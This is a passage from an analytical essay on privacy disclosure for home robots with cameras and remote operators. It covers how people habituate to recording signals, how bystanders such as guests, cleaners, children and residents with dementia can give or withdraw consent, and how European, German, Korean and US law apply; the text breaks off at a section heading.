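| Events the owner learns of | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| Chance of noticing the last signal | 10% | 38% | 70% |

The owner notices the daily announcement most often, but it is the same each time, so she learns of none of the 18 events from it. If the robot used it each morning to summarise the previous day, she would learn of about eight events, a day late, and be interrupted 90 times. With the event announcements, she learns of 14 and is interrupted a fifth as often.

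The advantage depends on events being rare. If operators joined often enough to bring the total to five events a day, the robot would make 450 announcements and the owner would notice only 93, or 21%. A household that relied heavily on operators would need to group their visits into fewer sessions. Recovery affects the comparison less. Without any recovery, the owner would notice 25 of the 90 daily announcements and still notice between 11 and 12 of the 18 event announcements.

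A guest starts getting used to the signal only when she arrives. If the robot speaks as she comes in, she has a 90% chance of noticing, however used to it the owner has become. If the robot speaks only in the morning, a guest who arrives on Friday evening hears nothing until Saturday.

All these parameters are made up, and there seems to be no trial of such a schedule on a robot. Software studies support some parts of it. Changing the look of a warning slowed habituation over three weeks in Vance and colleagues' field experiment, and daily summaries got people to change their settings over eight days. The evidence for spacing is weaker, because the overnight recovery in the brain-scanning study was small and the estimate from the field experiment was uncertain. Tying announcements to visitors, rooms and operators is an extrapolation from habituation theory and from phone reminders whose separate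 effect nobody has measured. People may also get used to speech at a different rate than they do to pop-ups.

### What the announcements cost

Every interruption gives the owner a reason to turn the announcements off. If each one carries a 1% chance that she does, the announcements have a 40% chance of still being on after 90 days under the daily schedule (0.99⁹⁰), and an 83% chance under the event schedule, which makes only 18 of them (0.99¹⁸). Turning them off also silences them for her guests, who may never know the announcements existed. Some of Almuhimedi and colleagues' participants liked a daily message, while others wanted one a week. Makers may also prefer fewer reminders, since some app developers feared that Apple's would put users off, according to MacRumors.

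Too many alerts can make people dismiss even important ones, a problem called alarm or alert fatigue. *Project Hermes* (2026), a design for health-monitoring devices, cites earlier findings that clinicians override 49% to 96% of drug-interaction warnings and other alerts. Some of those overrides were presumably correct, because an alert may not apply to the patient, but a clinician who is usually right to dismiss alerts will be quicker to dismiss an important one. Hermes therefore prompts the user at most once in 24 hours, with no more than five questions, and only when a signal passes a fairly high threshold.

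False alarms could easily outnumber a robot's real announcements. Suppose its software mistakes a resident in a new hat for a visitor twice a week. That makes about 26 false announcements in 90 days, against 18 real ones, so an owner would be right to assume that any given announcement is probably false. A strict daily limit wouldn't solve this, because a false alarm at breakfast could use up the announcement needed when an operator joins at noon. Announcements about operators should be exempt from any limit. The robot also doesn't need to guess when an operator joins, since the connection itself can trigger the announcement.

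Varying a signal can also make it harder to recognise. An owner may pay more attention to a sound that changes every week, but a guest who learned the sound on an earlier visit won't recognise the new one. Predictable signals can also be easier to understand. *I'm trying not to get hacked* (2026), a study of adults with intellectual and developmental disabilities, cites a reminder system for people with mild cognitive impairment in automated vehicles. The system combined predictable timing with cues to more than one sense and prompts that adapted to the user, which improved users' comprehension and reduced their anxiety. A robot could begin every operator session with the same tone and words, such as "Someone is watching", and vary only the details that follow, like the operator's name, the room and the reason.

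## How bystanders can give, refuse and withdraw consent

The owner is the person best placed to tell a visiting friend about the robot's cameras, but by the sixth month she hardly ever thinks about them. In the first week she would probably have mentioned them at the door. Now she explains the shower and the Wi-Fi password but not the cameras, which the friend has had no time to get used to. The friend can see the robot and might ask about it, but she is unlikely to ask about remote operators if she has never heard of them.

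A bystander's silence doesn't mean she agrees to be recorded. For *Walking with Robots* (2026), researchers filmed cleaning robots at an airport while wearing signs with a camera symbol and the words "recording for research". They kept their cameras in plain view, and nobody approached them to discuss the recording or ask to withdraw. Some of the hundreds of people who passed presumably never read the signs, and others had flights to catch. The researchers followed guidelines that don't require consent in public places, and did not claim that silence amounted to consent. They also blurred the faces in the extracts they published. A host can't justify recording guests the same way, because people expect more privacy in a home than in an airport.

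### Three conditions and four people

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines consent as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous indication" of a person's wishes. Seymour, Coté and Such (2023), in *Legal Obligation and Ethical Best Practice*, set out what this requires. People must know at least who is collecting the data and why. They must be free to refuse, which is doubtful under the regulation when the organisation has much more power than they do. They must also be able to withdraw at any time, as easily as they agreed. Consent is only one of several legal grounds for using someone's data, but these conditions are a good test of whether a person has really agreed.

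A refusal must also make a difference. Seymour and colleagues quote guidance from the UK's data protection regulator that asking for consent is misleading if the organisation would process the data anyway. Similarly, a host who asks "You don't mind the robot, do you?" with no intention of putting it away is at best informing the guest.

Bystanders differ widely in how far they meet these conditions. *Bystander Privacy in Smart Homes* (Saqib, He and colleagues, 2025) mentions devices that monitor babies, domestic workers and visitors at the door, and others that help care for the elderly.

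| Bystander | Information | Freedom to refuse | Way to withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dinner guest | Depends on the owner remembering | Can object or leave, at some social cost | Can object later, but has no account in which to delete anything |
| Cleaner | Her contract may say only "CCTV" | Refusing may cost her the job | Her data may remain after she leaves |
| Child | May not realise that a robot can pass on what it hears | Adults usually decide | Needs an adult to act |
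| Resident with dementia | May understand in the morning and forget by the afternoon | Depends on her capacity at the time | May not remember that she agreed |

The dinner guest has the most freedom to refuse, but she may not want to make a fuss in front of the other guests. The owner can make refusing easier by asking in the invitation whether the guest would like the robot put away. The guest can then answer privately, and the owner still has time to find someone else to carry the plates.

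A child can't meet the first condition alone. Berzuk, Corcoran and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Isn't Power*, discuss an experiment in which an autistic boy spent about 15 minutes with NAO, a small humanoid robot, and made more eye contact with it than with his teacher. They cite evidence that children tell robots secrets they would keep from adults, and they doubt that such a child would understand what the robot can do with those secrets. A parent can agree on his behalf, but companies usually offer take-it-or-leave-it terms, and a parent who thinks the child needs the robot may feel obliged to accept them.

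At a birthday party, the hosts can't consent on behalf of other people's children. A child's refusal should count even when her agreement would not be enough. If she hides from the robot, an adult should take it out of the room right away, whether or not the child understands data protection.

Suppose the resident with dementia lives with her daughter, who bought the robot. *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Armin and colleagues, 2026) recommends short prompts, large print, clear confirmation phrases and visible controls for consent and muting. These should help her on a good day, but on a bad day she may be frightened by a robot she welcomed at breakfast, and her earlier agreement is then a poor reason to keep filming her. The daughter could treat any sign of distress as a withdrawal of consent, and ask again only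 when her mother can follow the question.

Switching everything off could leave the mother without help if she falls. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues suggest using blurred or abstracted views where a system doesn't need detail, and storing summaries instead of raw data. The robot could switch to these methods when she objects to the camera, although she might object to them too if she understood them. The researchers also warn that clinicians may want detailed data while residents prefer strict limits, so the person who decides for her should not be the one who most wants the data.

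### A cleaner who cannot refuse

*These cameras are just like the Eye of Sauron* (He, Lei and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 18 domestic workers in the UK, including nannies and carers, about AI-driven cameras and speakers in their employers' homes. Several felt unable to turn down a job with intrusive surveillance because they might lose their income, endanger their visa or be blacklisted by an agency. The researchers conclude that such workers' consent is "largely nominal".

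Many of the workers had also received too little information to consent. Contracts used terms such as "CCTV" or "security systems", which could cover a camera that detects a baby's crying and logs how quickly the nanny responds. One live-in nanny said her contract for an earlier job mentioned no cameras, but there was one in her bedroom. Agencies could have explained the devices before a placement, but one worker's agency told her that privacy training was not part of its service, and another worker said agencies put their paying clients first.

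Withdrawing consent was no easier. One worker found her predecessor's name still stored in the employer's smart speaker and wondered, "if her name is still stored, what about mine?" Resigning would not delete any data the speaker had stored about her.

Some of the workers valued footage as evidence if a child's account of an incident differed from theirs, and some accepted hallway cameras under a clear agreement. The workers asked for a break area without monitoring, an explanation of what the employer was watching and why, and deletion of their data when the job ended. None of this requires new technology, but a worker who fears dismissal can't enforce it against her employer, so a law or an agency's standard contract could do more for her than a consent button on the robot.

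He and colleagues spoke only to workers, not employers, and did not inspect any devices. All the workers they recruited used smart devices in their own homes as well as at work. A cleaner who has never owned such a device would probably know even less about what her employer's robot could record.

### When the owner does the telling

The simplest mechanism is for the owner to tell people about the robot, but she may forget or choose not to. Device owners in a study by Choe and colleagues, cited by He and colleagues, were more reluctant to tell domestic workers about their devices than to tell family or friends. An employer who wants to check on a nanny may think that telling her would defeat the purpose.

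Camera manufacturers do little to prompt owners to consider bystanders' privacy. According to Help Net Security's *Connected homes*, an analysis of twenty camera brands' policies found that only a handful mentioned bystanders' privacy, mostly in general warnings. The policies rarely provided any way to alert bystanders or handle their objections.

A card by the front door can inform guests about the robot's sensing even if the owner forgets to. She will stop noticing the card within weeks, but it is meant for people who haven't seen it before. It could list the robot's sensing states and name the person to ask for a change. Guests who can't read it, or who come in through the garden, will still need someone to tell them.

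Telling a guest isn't enough, because the owner can't consent for her. Seymour and colleagues note that the GDPR allows one person to consent for another only with the authority to do so, and inviting someone to dinner doesn't give the owner that authority.

### When the robot asks aloud

Amazon's Alexa already has a spoken procedure for consent, which Seymour and colleagues illustrate with a taxi service. When a user asks for a ride, the taxi company's software explains why it needs her name, location and phone number. Alexa then asks for her permission and tells her that she can say "I approve" or "no".

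When an Amazon voice assistant asks a user for consent, the user has eight seconds to answer. *Can you meaningfully consent in eight seconds?* (Seymour, Coté and Such, 2022) warns that asking "on the fly" can undermine informed consent. The deadline puts pressure on users, and speech can convey only a little information in that time. Users also have to withdraw consent by a different route from the one they used to give it, and they can't tell from the voice whether Amazon or another company, such as a taxi firm, is speaking.

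For the 2023 paper, eight experts from universities, industry and public policy rated 41 possible requirements for spoken consent. Seven scored highly for relevance, feasibility and ease of use. These would require the device to ask for consent in a distinct voice, get a clear spoken yes, explain how to withdraw, and say whether the company will track the user. A voice command would revoke access. The company running the platform would require software developers to publish privacy policies and would regularly check that the links still worked.

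The experts were considering people who use a device, so a robot that asks guests would need some changes. It might say, "I use cameras to move around. May I also save video of this evening to train the company's AI? You can say yes or no, and you can say 'stop saving' at any time." If the guest doesn't answer, the robot should treat that as a no, because she may not have heard the question or realised it was for her.

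Getting consent from a group is harder than getting it from one person. If each of six guests has a 90% chance of agreeing, and they decide independently, all six will agree only 53% of the time (0.9⁶). In practice they will hear one another's answers, and the last to speak may say yes to avoid spoiling the evening. The robot may also fail to identify who answered. Seymour and colleagues cite earlier work that found high error rates when voice assistants tried to recognise a particular speaker. One refusal therefore has to stop the robot from saving video of anyone, unless it can leave out the guest who refused.

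### When the bystander sends a signal

Al Aaraj and Markopoulou (2025), in *BLINDSPOT*, built a system that runs on an ordinary phone and blurs an individual bystander's face at her request, before the phone stores or sends the video. She can ask by swiping a hand across her face from left to right, wearing a small LED that flashes a coded message, or carrying a radio tag that sends the request by Bluetooth and uses ultra-wideband radio to show where she is. For each signal, the software finds her face, checks that the signal comes from about the same distance as the face, and then blurs it. The distance check is meant to stop one person from signalling for another. A swipe in the other direction removes the blur.

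The researchers tried each combination of conditions 20 times per person.

| Accuracy | Hand swipe | LED | Radio tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 metre, normal indoor light | 100% | 100% | 85% |
| 3 metres, normal indoor light | 90% | 95% | 95% |
| 10 metres, normal indoor light | Out of range | 85% | 95% |
| 10 metres, bright light | Out of range | 65% | Unaffected by light |
| Six people moving, 2 to 6 metres away | 82.5% | 82% | 90% |
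| Typical delay | 0.2 seconds | 0.6 seconds | 2 seconds |

The LED was a clear improvement on the pair's earlier system, BystandARIA, which averaged 85% across lighting conditions and fell to 80% at its maximum tested range of four metres. But with 20 trials, a result of 95% is compatible with a true rate from about 75% to nearly 100%. The bright-light test used 1,000 lux, and direct sunlight can be a hundred times as bright, so the LED might do much worse in it.

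Al Aaraj and Markopoulou recommend the tag where discretion or reliability matters most. The hand swipe needs no equipment and did better in a living room, where a guest is usually within two metres of the robot, but its false alarms reached about 9% when six people were moving around. For example, a guest might accidentally remove her own blur by brushing her hair aside in the wrong direction.

Four of the five people who tried all three methods liked the tag best, mainly because nobody could see them using it. Some also wanted to check the phone's screen to see whether it had received their request. A guest who signals to a robot has no screen to check, so the robot would need to confirm each request with a word or a nod.

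Every face starts out unblurred, so the system protects only people who know about the camera and know how to refuse. This excludes the friend nobody has told. It may also exclude blind people, since those Bhat and Zhao interviewed often couldn't tell whether a robot had a camera. Blurring the guest's face still leaves her voice, clothes and build in the recording, and Al Aaraj and Markopoulou note that AI models may be able to identify her from such clues. They add that cameras and signals have no common standard, so her tag would work only with devices whose makers chose to support it.

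### When the device leaves strangers out by default

A robot that navigates by camera has to sense guests, but it can be set not to store or send a guest's image unless she agrees. This default protects her even if the owner forgets to mention the robot and she never notices it.

Deciding when someone has agreed is difficult. BystandAR, an earlier system for augmented-reality headsets, infers from the wearer's gaze and speech who the wearer is interacting with, and protects everyone else. Al Aaraj and Markopoulou report that it protected bystanders 98.1% of the time in a test with two people at a distance of two metres. They object that a stranger who gives the wearer directions would lose her protection without having agreed to it. A robot with the same rule would start saving video of a guest if she asked it for the salt.

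The owner could reasonably object to the default, because she may want a recording of a burglar, who is also a stranger. She could let the robot store video of strangers only when she is out and has set the alarm. But cleaners often work while the owner is out, so she would have to turn the alarm off for them, as she would for a family member.

### Recognising the person who refuses

If a guest refuses consent on Friday and comes back the following month, the robot can honour her refusal only if it can recognise her. Cardea, another earlier system, handled this by having people register their faces and preferences in advance, so the people who most wanted to avoid cameras had to have a permanent record of their faces stored in a database.

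BLINDSPOT avoids this by giving each face a temporary number and deleting that number one second after the face leaves the picture. When the guest reappears, the software treats her as someone new and leaves her face unblurred. This might be tolerable for a phone that films for a minute, but a robot turns its head all evening. If she goes out of view 20 times and signals once each time she returns, with a 95% chance of success each time, the chance that the robot detects every signal is only 36% (0.95²⁰).

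A device she carries could repeat the request for her. BLINDSPOT's LED message has 18 bits, of which six mark the beginning, eight carry the command and four check for errors. It can convey "blur this face" without identifying her. A radio tag needs more care, because anyone with a receiver can recognise her if the tag always transmits the same Bluetooth address.

If a robot leaves strangers out by default, it needs to recognise only the people who have agreed, which removes most of the problem. The robot tutor that Nilgar and colleagues built did something similar to decide who should see its feedback. It registered the learner from 50 samples of face and posture, treated anyone who didn't match as a bystander, and deleted the learner's profile after the task. A home robot could register its owner in the same way and keep no profile of anyone else. It would then treat a flatmate who refuses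 to register as a stranger every day, as she wants.

The robot must still examine a guest's face for a moment to find that it doesn't match the owner's. It will also make mistakes, and the guest it is most likely to mistake for the owner is probably her sister. The maker could set a strict threshold for a match, so that the robot fails to recognize the owner more often than it mistakes someone else for her. The owner would then lose some of her own video, but she chose to buy the robot.

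### Whether information is enough

All these mechanisms assume that a person who understands the facts can act on them. Berzuk and colleagues argue that this assumption often fails with social robots. Valid consent requires people to take in the information they receive. But social robots are designed to trigger responses that people have to other living beings, some of which appear in infancy, and knowing that the robot is a machine doesn't stop these responses. Someone who has read that a robot has a camera in its chest may still relax when it closes its eyes.

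Berzuk and colleagues' most striking evidence is an experiment in which people did a series of dull tasks, knowing they could stop at any time. When they tried to stop, a robot urged them to continue, and nearly half obeyed. In another study, a robot got people to disclose intimate information by first telling them "secrets" of its own. Berzuk and colleagues compare the makers of such robots to bars, which have a legal duty to protect their customers because they profit from them while impairing their judgement.

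These experiments show that robots can pressure people into doing things, but they didn't test whether people agree to being filmed. In the dull-task experiment, participants may also have obeyed because they thought the researchers wanted them to. Charming people also get agreement that they perhaps shouldn't, but we don't usually conclude that nobody can consent to their requests.

The best reply is that robots do influence people, so the robot shouldn't be the one to ask. A guest can decide about video by reading a card or answering a message before she meets the robot. If the robot has to ask, it can use a plain voice, keep its face still and accept the first no. Berzuk and colleagues suggest something similar, confining a robot's misleading features to areas that matter little to the consent decision. Researchers could test the reply by making the same request to guests through a friendly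 robot and on a printed card. If 80% agreed when the robot asked and 50% when they read the card, the robot's manner would account for much of its success in getting consent.

This reply works for the dinner guest, whose main difficulty is the robot's charm. It doesn't much help a young child, who can't understand the card either, or a cleaner who understands it but needs the job. Limits that apply whatever anyone has agreed to, such as no cameras in bedrooms, protect them better than any form of consent.

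### How long one consent should last

The experts whom Seymour and colleagues consulted disliked the idea of asking users to renew consent at regular intervals. One predicted "customer fatigue / habituation / lack of attention", and another thought that "asking once should suffice". The idea came from earlier research arguing that people choose more freely when they can review their decision several times. The experts preferred to let users set general rules in advance, but one objected that consent has to be tied to a purpose, so blanket consent would not count.

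The first expert's worry fits the evidence on habituation. If a resident's attention to a daily consent question fell as fast as the illustrative curve shows for a recording light, they would be answering mostly by reflex within two months, and a reflexive yes is hardly better than one given half a year earlier.

Asking for consent only once is also a problem, because people can forget that they are being sensed. Some of the students who agreed to live among sensors in the French flat later said that they forgot about them. Forgetting doesn't cancel consent, but residents are supposed to be able to withdraw it at any time, and they can't do that while they have forgotten about it. They therefore need occasional reminders that they can change their minds. The reminders don't need an answer, and residents need to be asked again only when something changes.

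A guest's consent would naturally end with the visit. She agreed to one evening, for one purpose, and if the robot keeps no record of her face, it will have to ask again next time anyway. Phones similarly offer permissions that expire when the user closes the app. A cleaner's consent could last as long as the job, but should lapse if the employer adds a device or an update gives an old camera a new ability, such as detecting crying. A resident with dementia may need a fresh decision every day. A child asked for permission each time a robot used her data would probably get used to the question as quickly as anyone else, so her parents could instead set narrow limits once, and she could review them when she is old enough to understand them.

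Withdrawing consent should also affect what the robot has already recorded. If a guest's video goes to the maker's servers as she speaks and the company trains an AI model on it, withdrawing consent the next morning may stop only future recording. If the robot held the video in the flat for a day or two before sending it, she could still change her mind after talking to the owner. Similarly, one of the domestic workers proposed that employers be required to erase all recordings when a job ends unless the worker chooses to let them be kept.

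## Which disclosure duties last after the novelty has gone

A robot's owner or maker may have to give a guest information about it even when neither needs her consent. In Europe, a company that uses data about her must usually tell her so at the time of collection, whatever its legal grounds. The law is fairly clear about this first notice, but it provides much less for the sixth month, when the owner has long had all the information and no longer thinks about it.

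### The duty to inform at the moment of collection

Under Article 13 of the GDPR, a "controller" (whoever decides why and how to use someone's data) that collects data directly from a person must inform them at the time. Under Article 14, which covers data from other sources, the controller has up to a month, and doesn't have to inform people at all if doing so would take disproportionate effort. A company that films strangers would therefore prefer to come under Article 14.

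Ticket inspectors for Storstockholms Lokaltrafik, Stockholm's public transport company, wore body cameras that recorded video and sound throughout their shifts, as Pingen (2026) explains in *ECJ Clarifies GDPR Information Duties for Body Cameras in Public Transport*. The cameras overwrote the footage after one minute by default, according to A&O Shearman's *CJEU delivers preliminary ruling on obligation to provide information* (2026). The Swedish privacy authority fined the company, partly because the company had not given passengers enough information. The company argued that it had collected the data indirectly.

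The EU Court of Justice ruled in December 2025 that data collection can be direct even if the person on camera does nothing and doesn't know about it, according to its press release on the case, *GDPR* (CJEU, 2025). The controller must therefore give that person certain information immediately, including who the controller is, why it wants the data, who will receive them, how long it will keep them, and that the person can ask for access and erasure. The controller may put the most important points on a warning sign and the rest somewhere easy to find.

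By the same logic, a robot that looks at a guest collects data directly from her. If the maker is a controller, it must give her the main facts as she walks in, and a privacy policy she might read later is not enough. The inspectors' cameras closely resemble a robot that senses all day and keeps only some of what it picks up. But passengers meet an inspector for a minute or two, so the Court had no reason to consider people who live with the camera.

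### The household exemption

The GDPR does not apply to "purely personal or household" activities. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, gives examples in its *Statement on Smart glasses* (2026). The exemption covers someone who shares a video only with a friend or relative, or who uses the glasses for translation in private, but not someone who posts the video on a public account. An owner whose robot only does her laundry therefore owes her guests nothing under the GDPR. She may lose the exemption if she uses the robot to check on a cleaner, since managing an employee is hardly a purely personal activity, but the statement doesn't discuss that case.

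The exemption protects only the owner. The maker, or the company that runs the AI, is a controller if it decides why and how to use the data. 1X, which uses data from customers' homes to build its AI, would presumably be a controller if it sold NEO in Europe.

The Hamburg authority, whose tests found the light on Ray-Ban Meta glasses hard to see, applies the exemption more narrowly in its September report. According to PPC Land's summary, the authority exempts a grandparent who films a birthday party, but considers a commuter whose glasses can have an AI analyse strangers on the train to be more like someone operating a body camera, and a controller alongside Meta. MLex's *Meta AI Glasses use will usually breach EU privacy rules* (2026) reports that, as a result, wearers generally may not record people beyond their close family and friends.

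A wearer who is a controller needs a legal basis for filming, and the authority considered consent and legitimate interest. Drawing on the bodycam ruling, it said consent requires the bystander to know at the time who is filming and why. She can't learn either from a faint light. Legitimate interest requires a genuine interest, a real need to use the data, and a balance that favours the wearer over the bystander. The authority concluded that the balance would favour the bystander in most everyday situations because the glasses can film so discreetly. It thought a blind wearer who needs the camera to get around might sometimes be an exception, partly because a cane or guide dog makes such wearers recognisable.

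The Hamburg authority is strictest about AI training. If the wearer leaves training switched on, her use is no longer purely personal, because the data go to Meta for its own purposes. She and Meta become joint controllers, and each needs a legal basis for processing bystanders' data. The authority thinks neither can realistically find one. In May 2025 a court in Cologne let Meta train its AI on public posts by adult users. The authority replies that a passer-by has published nothing, has no Meta account, and gets no chance to object beforehand.

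If courts applied this reasoning to home robots, an owner who let the maker train its AI on her footage would owe her guests a proper notice, which would surprise most owners. An owner who had opted out would probably be exempt. But a dinner party is closer to the birthday example than to the train example, and this is one authority's view about glasses, on which no court has ruled.

### What European regulators now expect of makers

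The EDPB adopted its statement on 13 October 2026, a month after the Hamburg report, and put more of the burden on companies. It says companies that are controllers "should not rely on the users' actions" to meet their own duties, such as informing other people whose data the glasses collect. By contrast, recent guidance from Norwegian and French regulators had largely left it to the public to behave decently, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The two approaches can coexist, since a wearer and a company may each have duties. But a company will now find it harder to answer a complaint by pointing to terms that tell wearers to ask permission.

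The EDPB also thinks that ordinary privacy notices don't work for bystanders, because a maker has no relationship with them and no way to contact them. It adds that consent obtained after the recording is invalid, according to SmarterArticles' *Smart Glasses Film Strangers* (2026). A host who relied on consent as her legal basis for saving a robot's video of dinner guests would therefore need to get it before the robot started recording.

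In the EDPB's summary, its chair, Anu Talus, suggests bright lights, sounds, voice commands that others can hear, phone notifications, and frames that look different from ordinary glasses. The warnings should be "reliable, hard to ignore, and always up to date". SmarterArticles adds that lights should be visible in many lighting conditions and as hard to disable as current technology allows, and that the device should not record while the light is covered. The EDPB points out in its footnotes that blind people can't see a light, and that others may mistake a white one for a reflection of the sun.

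According to the Taiwanese news report *歐盟發布智慧眼鏡隱私指引 防堵錄影功能侵害民眾權益* (何, 2026), the phone notification would work over Bluetooth. Because it would be opt-in, it would reach only people who already knew enough about the problem to sign up. A robot maker could reach more people by sending guests a notice when they join the Wi-Fi, since they are already holding their phones.

The EDPB's statement on smart glasses is not binding, the Danish newspaper B.T. reports in *EU-råd vil gøre smartbrillers optagelser mere tydelige* (2026). Rijo (2026), in *EDPB says smart glasses makers can't rely on wearers*, adds that it isn't even a set of formal guidelines and names no manufacturer. A company can legally ignore the suggested shutter sound, but the GDPR itself still requires it to inform people, and a regulator that had signed up to the statement would be unlikely to accept a small white light as enough.

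Regulators had doubted these lights for years. The EU's data protection supervisor wrote in its report on smart glasses that lights and sounds did not work well in crowded public places (EDPS, 2019). CNIL, the French regulator, compiled the positions of the G7 authorities in *Smart glasses* (2026), which notes a complaint that nobody has tested the lights thoroughly in the field. CNIL advises wearers to tell people nearby when the device is active, avoid using it in sensitive places, and stop recording as soon as they no longer need to.

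### Rules about the device itself

Section 8 of Germany's law on telecommunications and digital services, the TDDDG, bans devices that imitate another object or pass for an everyday one, and that are particularly suitable for secret recording and intended for it. Nobody may own, make, import or sell them, according to the translation in DATUREX's *§ 8 TDDDG Misuse of Telecommunications Installations*. Notebookcheck reports that the penalty is a fine or up to two years in prison. Schwenke (2017) traces the ban to 1986, when legislators were thinking of spies' bugs. The regulator later used it against My Friend Cayla, a talking doll with a microphone and an internet connection.

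That regulator is the Federal Network Agency, or Bundesnetzagentur. Bundesnetzagentur (2023) warned Christmas shoppers that smart glasses needed a light or sound signal to be legal in Germany. Bundesnetzagentur (2024) also named robot vacuum cleaners, and the agency's president said that people must be able to recognise "clearly and easily" that a device is recording them. The agency has since declined to ban the Ray-Ban Meta glasses. HateAid, a Berlin organisation that supports victims of digital violence, thinks that decision was wrong, and its *Big Brother is watching* (2026) announces a criminal complaint against the managers of Meta, Ray-Ban, Oakley and several retailers. Prosecutors may therefore have to decide whether a camera is still secret if many people miss its light.

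The German ban would probably not cover a humanoid robot, which doesn't pass for anything else, although it might cover a home sensor built to look like a lamp. Because the ban depends on the device's design, a robot that everyone noticed on the first day is still legal after the household has stopped noticing it.

Since September 2023, Article 25-2 of South Korea's Personal Information Protection Act has covered cameras that people wear or carry, or that are mounted on vehicles, drones or robots. A business that films people in public places with such a camera must indicate that it is filming, for example with a light, a sound or a sign. It may then film anyone who could have known about the filming and did not refuse, provided that this doesn't unfairly infringe their rights. The business can therefore film people who missed the signal, which is worrying because, on average, only about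 a quarter of people in the webcam experiments noticed the light. The rule would apply to a delivery robot on the pavement but not to a household robot in a private flat.

### American recording laws and the case for leaving them alone

NEO's first customers live in the United States, which has no general federal privacy law like the GDPR but does have laws about recording conversations. Federal law lets someone record a conversation if she takes part in it or if at least one participant has agreed. California and several other states require everyone's agreement if the conversation is confidential.

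In most states, an owner who chats with her guest can legally let the robot record them both. If she goes to bed and leaves two guests talking in the kitchen, nobody in the conversation has agreed to be recorded, and she or the maker could face legal action if the robot stores their words. These laws cover sound much more fully than images, so filming the guests without sound might not break them.

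Under California's law, a conversation isn't confidential if the people in it could reasonably expect someone to overhear or record it. A maker could argue that nobody expects privacy beside a robot with a lit ring on its head. A clearer signal might therefore weaken a guest's legal protection, and so might the spread of such robots. Because the test is what people could reasonably expect, a guest who had forgotten about the robot could lose the protection even if she believed the conversation was private.

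In *How Existing Laws Can Address Surveillance Fears About Smart Glasses*, Ambrose (2026), who writes for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank, argues that policymakers don't need new rules for the technology. All 50 states have laws on recording conversations, many of them from the 1960s. Courts in New York bar visitors from wearing smart glasses, but they also bar filming with phones. Critics made similar complaints about phone cameras, and about cameras before that. A person with bad intentions can already stream all day from a phone that has no warning light. Where the law does need strengthening, Ambrose would target accessories that defeat the recording light, much as existing laws ban radar jammers and covers that hide number plates from toll cameras.

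The last proposal is good, and Ambrose is right that a rule about glasses alone will look dated when the next device arrives. Governor Gavin Newsom of California raised a related concern in September when he vetoed a bill to punish recording with smart glasses in places such as changing rooms and clinics. 何 reports that he thought the bill's definition of a wearable recording device was too broad.

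The comparison with phones is weaker. People usually hold up a phone to film, and bystanders recognize the gesture, but glasses and robots give them no such cue. Recording laws also mostly punish wrongdoers afterwards, and the owner of a household robot is doing nothing wrong. A guest in the home wants to know whether anyone can see her, rather than to sue someone later, and a law about secret recordings doesn't require anyone to tell her.

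Some existing law applies to ordinary use. CNIL describes a class action in California that accuses Meta of failing to disclose that contractors review video from its glasses, some of it showing people naked or in the bathroom. If the suit succeeds, companies that employ remote operators will have a strong reason to tell customers about them, but that would not inform the customers' guests.

### Whether any rule addresses fading attention

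Nobody seems to have written any of these rules for people who have stopped noticing that they are being observed. Article 13 of the GDPR requires controllers to inform people whenever they collect data from them, which a robot does every minute, but it lifts that duty where the person "already has the information". The GDPR doesn't distinguish between having information and having it in mind. An owner who read the notice in January still has the information in June, in the sense that it is in her app and she could repeat most of it if asked.

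The closest thing to a rule is in guidelines on transparency that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2018. Because long-standing users of a service may not recall what the company told them at the start, the authorities recommend, but do not require, that controllers keep the information easy to find and consider whether, and how often, to remind people of it. These are reminders that a privacy notice exists, which would hardly help an owner who wants to know whether an operator is watching her now.

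Talus's phrase "hard to ignore" could also help, depending on how long the warning has to stay hard to ignore. To make the phrase cover month six, regulators would have to ask makers for six-month tests, and no regulator has proposed that.

However, the Digital Omnibus, a pending package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, would let some controllers skip the notice when they have reasonable grounds to assume that the person already knows who they are and why they want the data. This exemption would apply only where the controller has a clear and limited relationship with the person and its business is not data-intensive, so a company that sends video from people's bedrooms to its servers should not qualify. The package would also confirm that companies can rely on legitimate interest to develop AI, subject to a balancing test and a right to object. That would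 make it easier to challenge the Hamburg authority's conclusions about training, although a guest who doesn't know about the robot can't use a right to object.

### An argument for continuing disclosure

If the law doesn't require disclosure to continue, there may still be a moral duty. The argument for one has four premises.

1. People adjust what they say and do to whether they think they are under observation at that moment.
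2. They have an interest in making that adjustment for themselves.
3. Habituation removes the thought of the sensor but leaves the background knowledge that it is there.
4. Once the thought has gone, a notice from the first day contributes only to background knowledge.

So a single notice at the start doesn't protect, throughout the period of sensing, people's choice about what to reveal. If the notice was meant to protect that choice, people need further disclosure later for the same reason.

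There is good evidence for the first premise. The EDPB says only that people who feel watched may "alter their behaviour, suppress spontaneity", but researchers have observed this. Some of the speaker owners in Riyadh and Jeddah muted the microphone before sensitive conversations, and the Helsinki households hid activities from their cameras. The evidence for the third premise is weaker. The premise fits the laboratory work on habituation and what several students in the French flat said, but nobody has measured how often people who live with a robot think about its cameras.

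Someone could reject the second premise by arguing that privacy depends on what happens to the data. If software deletes every image within a second and no person ever sees one, the owner who walked past undressed has arguably lost nothing, even though she would have covered up if she had thought about it. This position is reasonable when the robot doesn't keep what it senses. It is much harder to defend when the robot is storing images or someone is watching live, so the argument is stronger in those cases.

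### Is background knowledge enough?

The first objection is that an adult who knows about a robot's cameras is responsible for remembering them. We don't put up new speed-limit signs whenever a driver stops reading the old ones. The owner chose the robot, read the notice and can check the app at any time.

This is convincing where the facts stay the same. If the robot's cameras are always on while it works, its owner can form a habit, such as getting dressed before the robot leaves its dock, and the habit will protect her even on days when she doesn't think about the cameras.

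The argument for relying on what an owner remembers from an earlier disclosure is less convincing when the facts change without her seeing it. Suppose her robot works 21 hours a week, and an operator watches for 50 minutes of that time. From what she read in January, she knows there is a 4% chance that someone is watching at any given moment, but she doesn't know when. She can behave for all 21 hours as if a stranger were in the room, or accept that an operator will sometimes see her when she would rather not be seen.

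Researchers could test the objection by reminding people at random moments that the robot is storing video and noting whether they change what they are doing. Background knowledge was probably enough if hardly anyone closes a door or changes the subject, but not if a third of them do. Participants would also need an off switch they could use freely, because people who feel they have no choice about being recorded might not react even if they mind.

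Background knowledge is no answer at all for a guest who has never had any.

### Do people prefer to forget?

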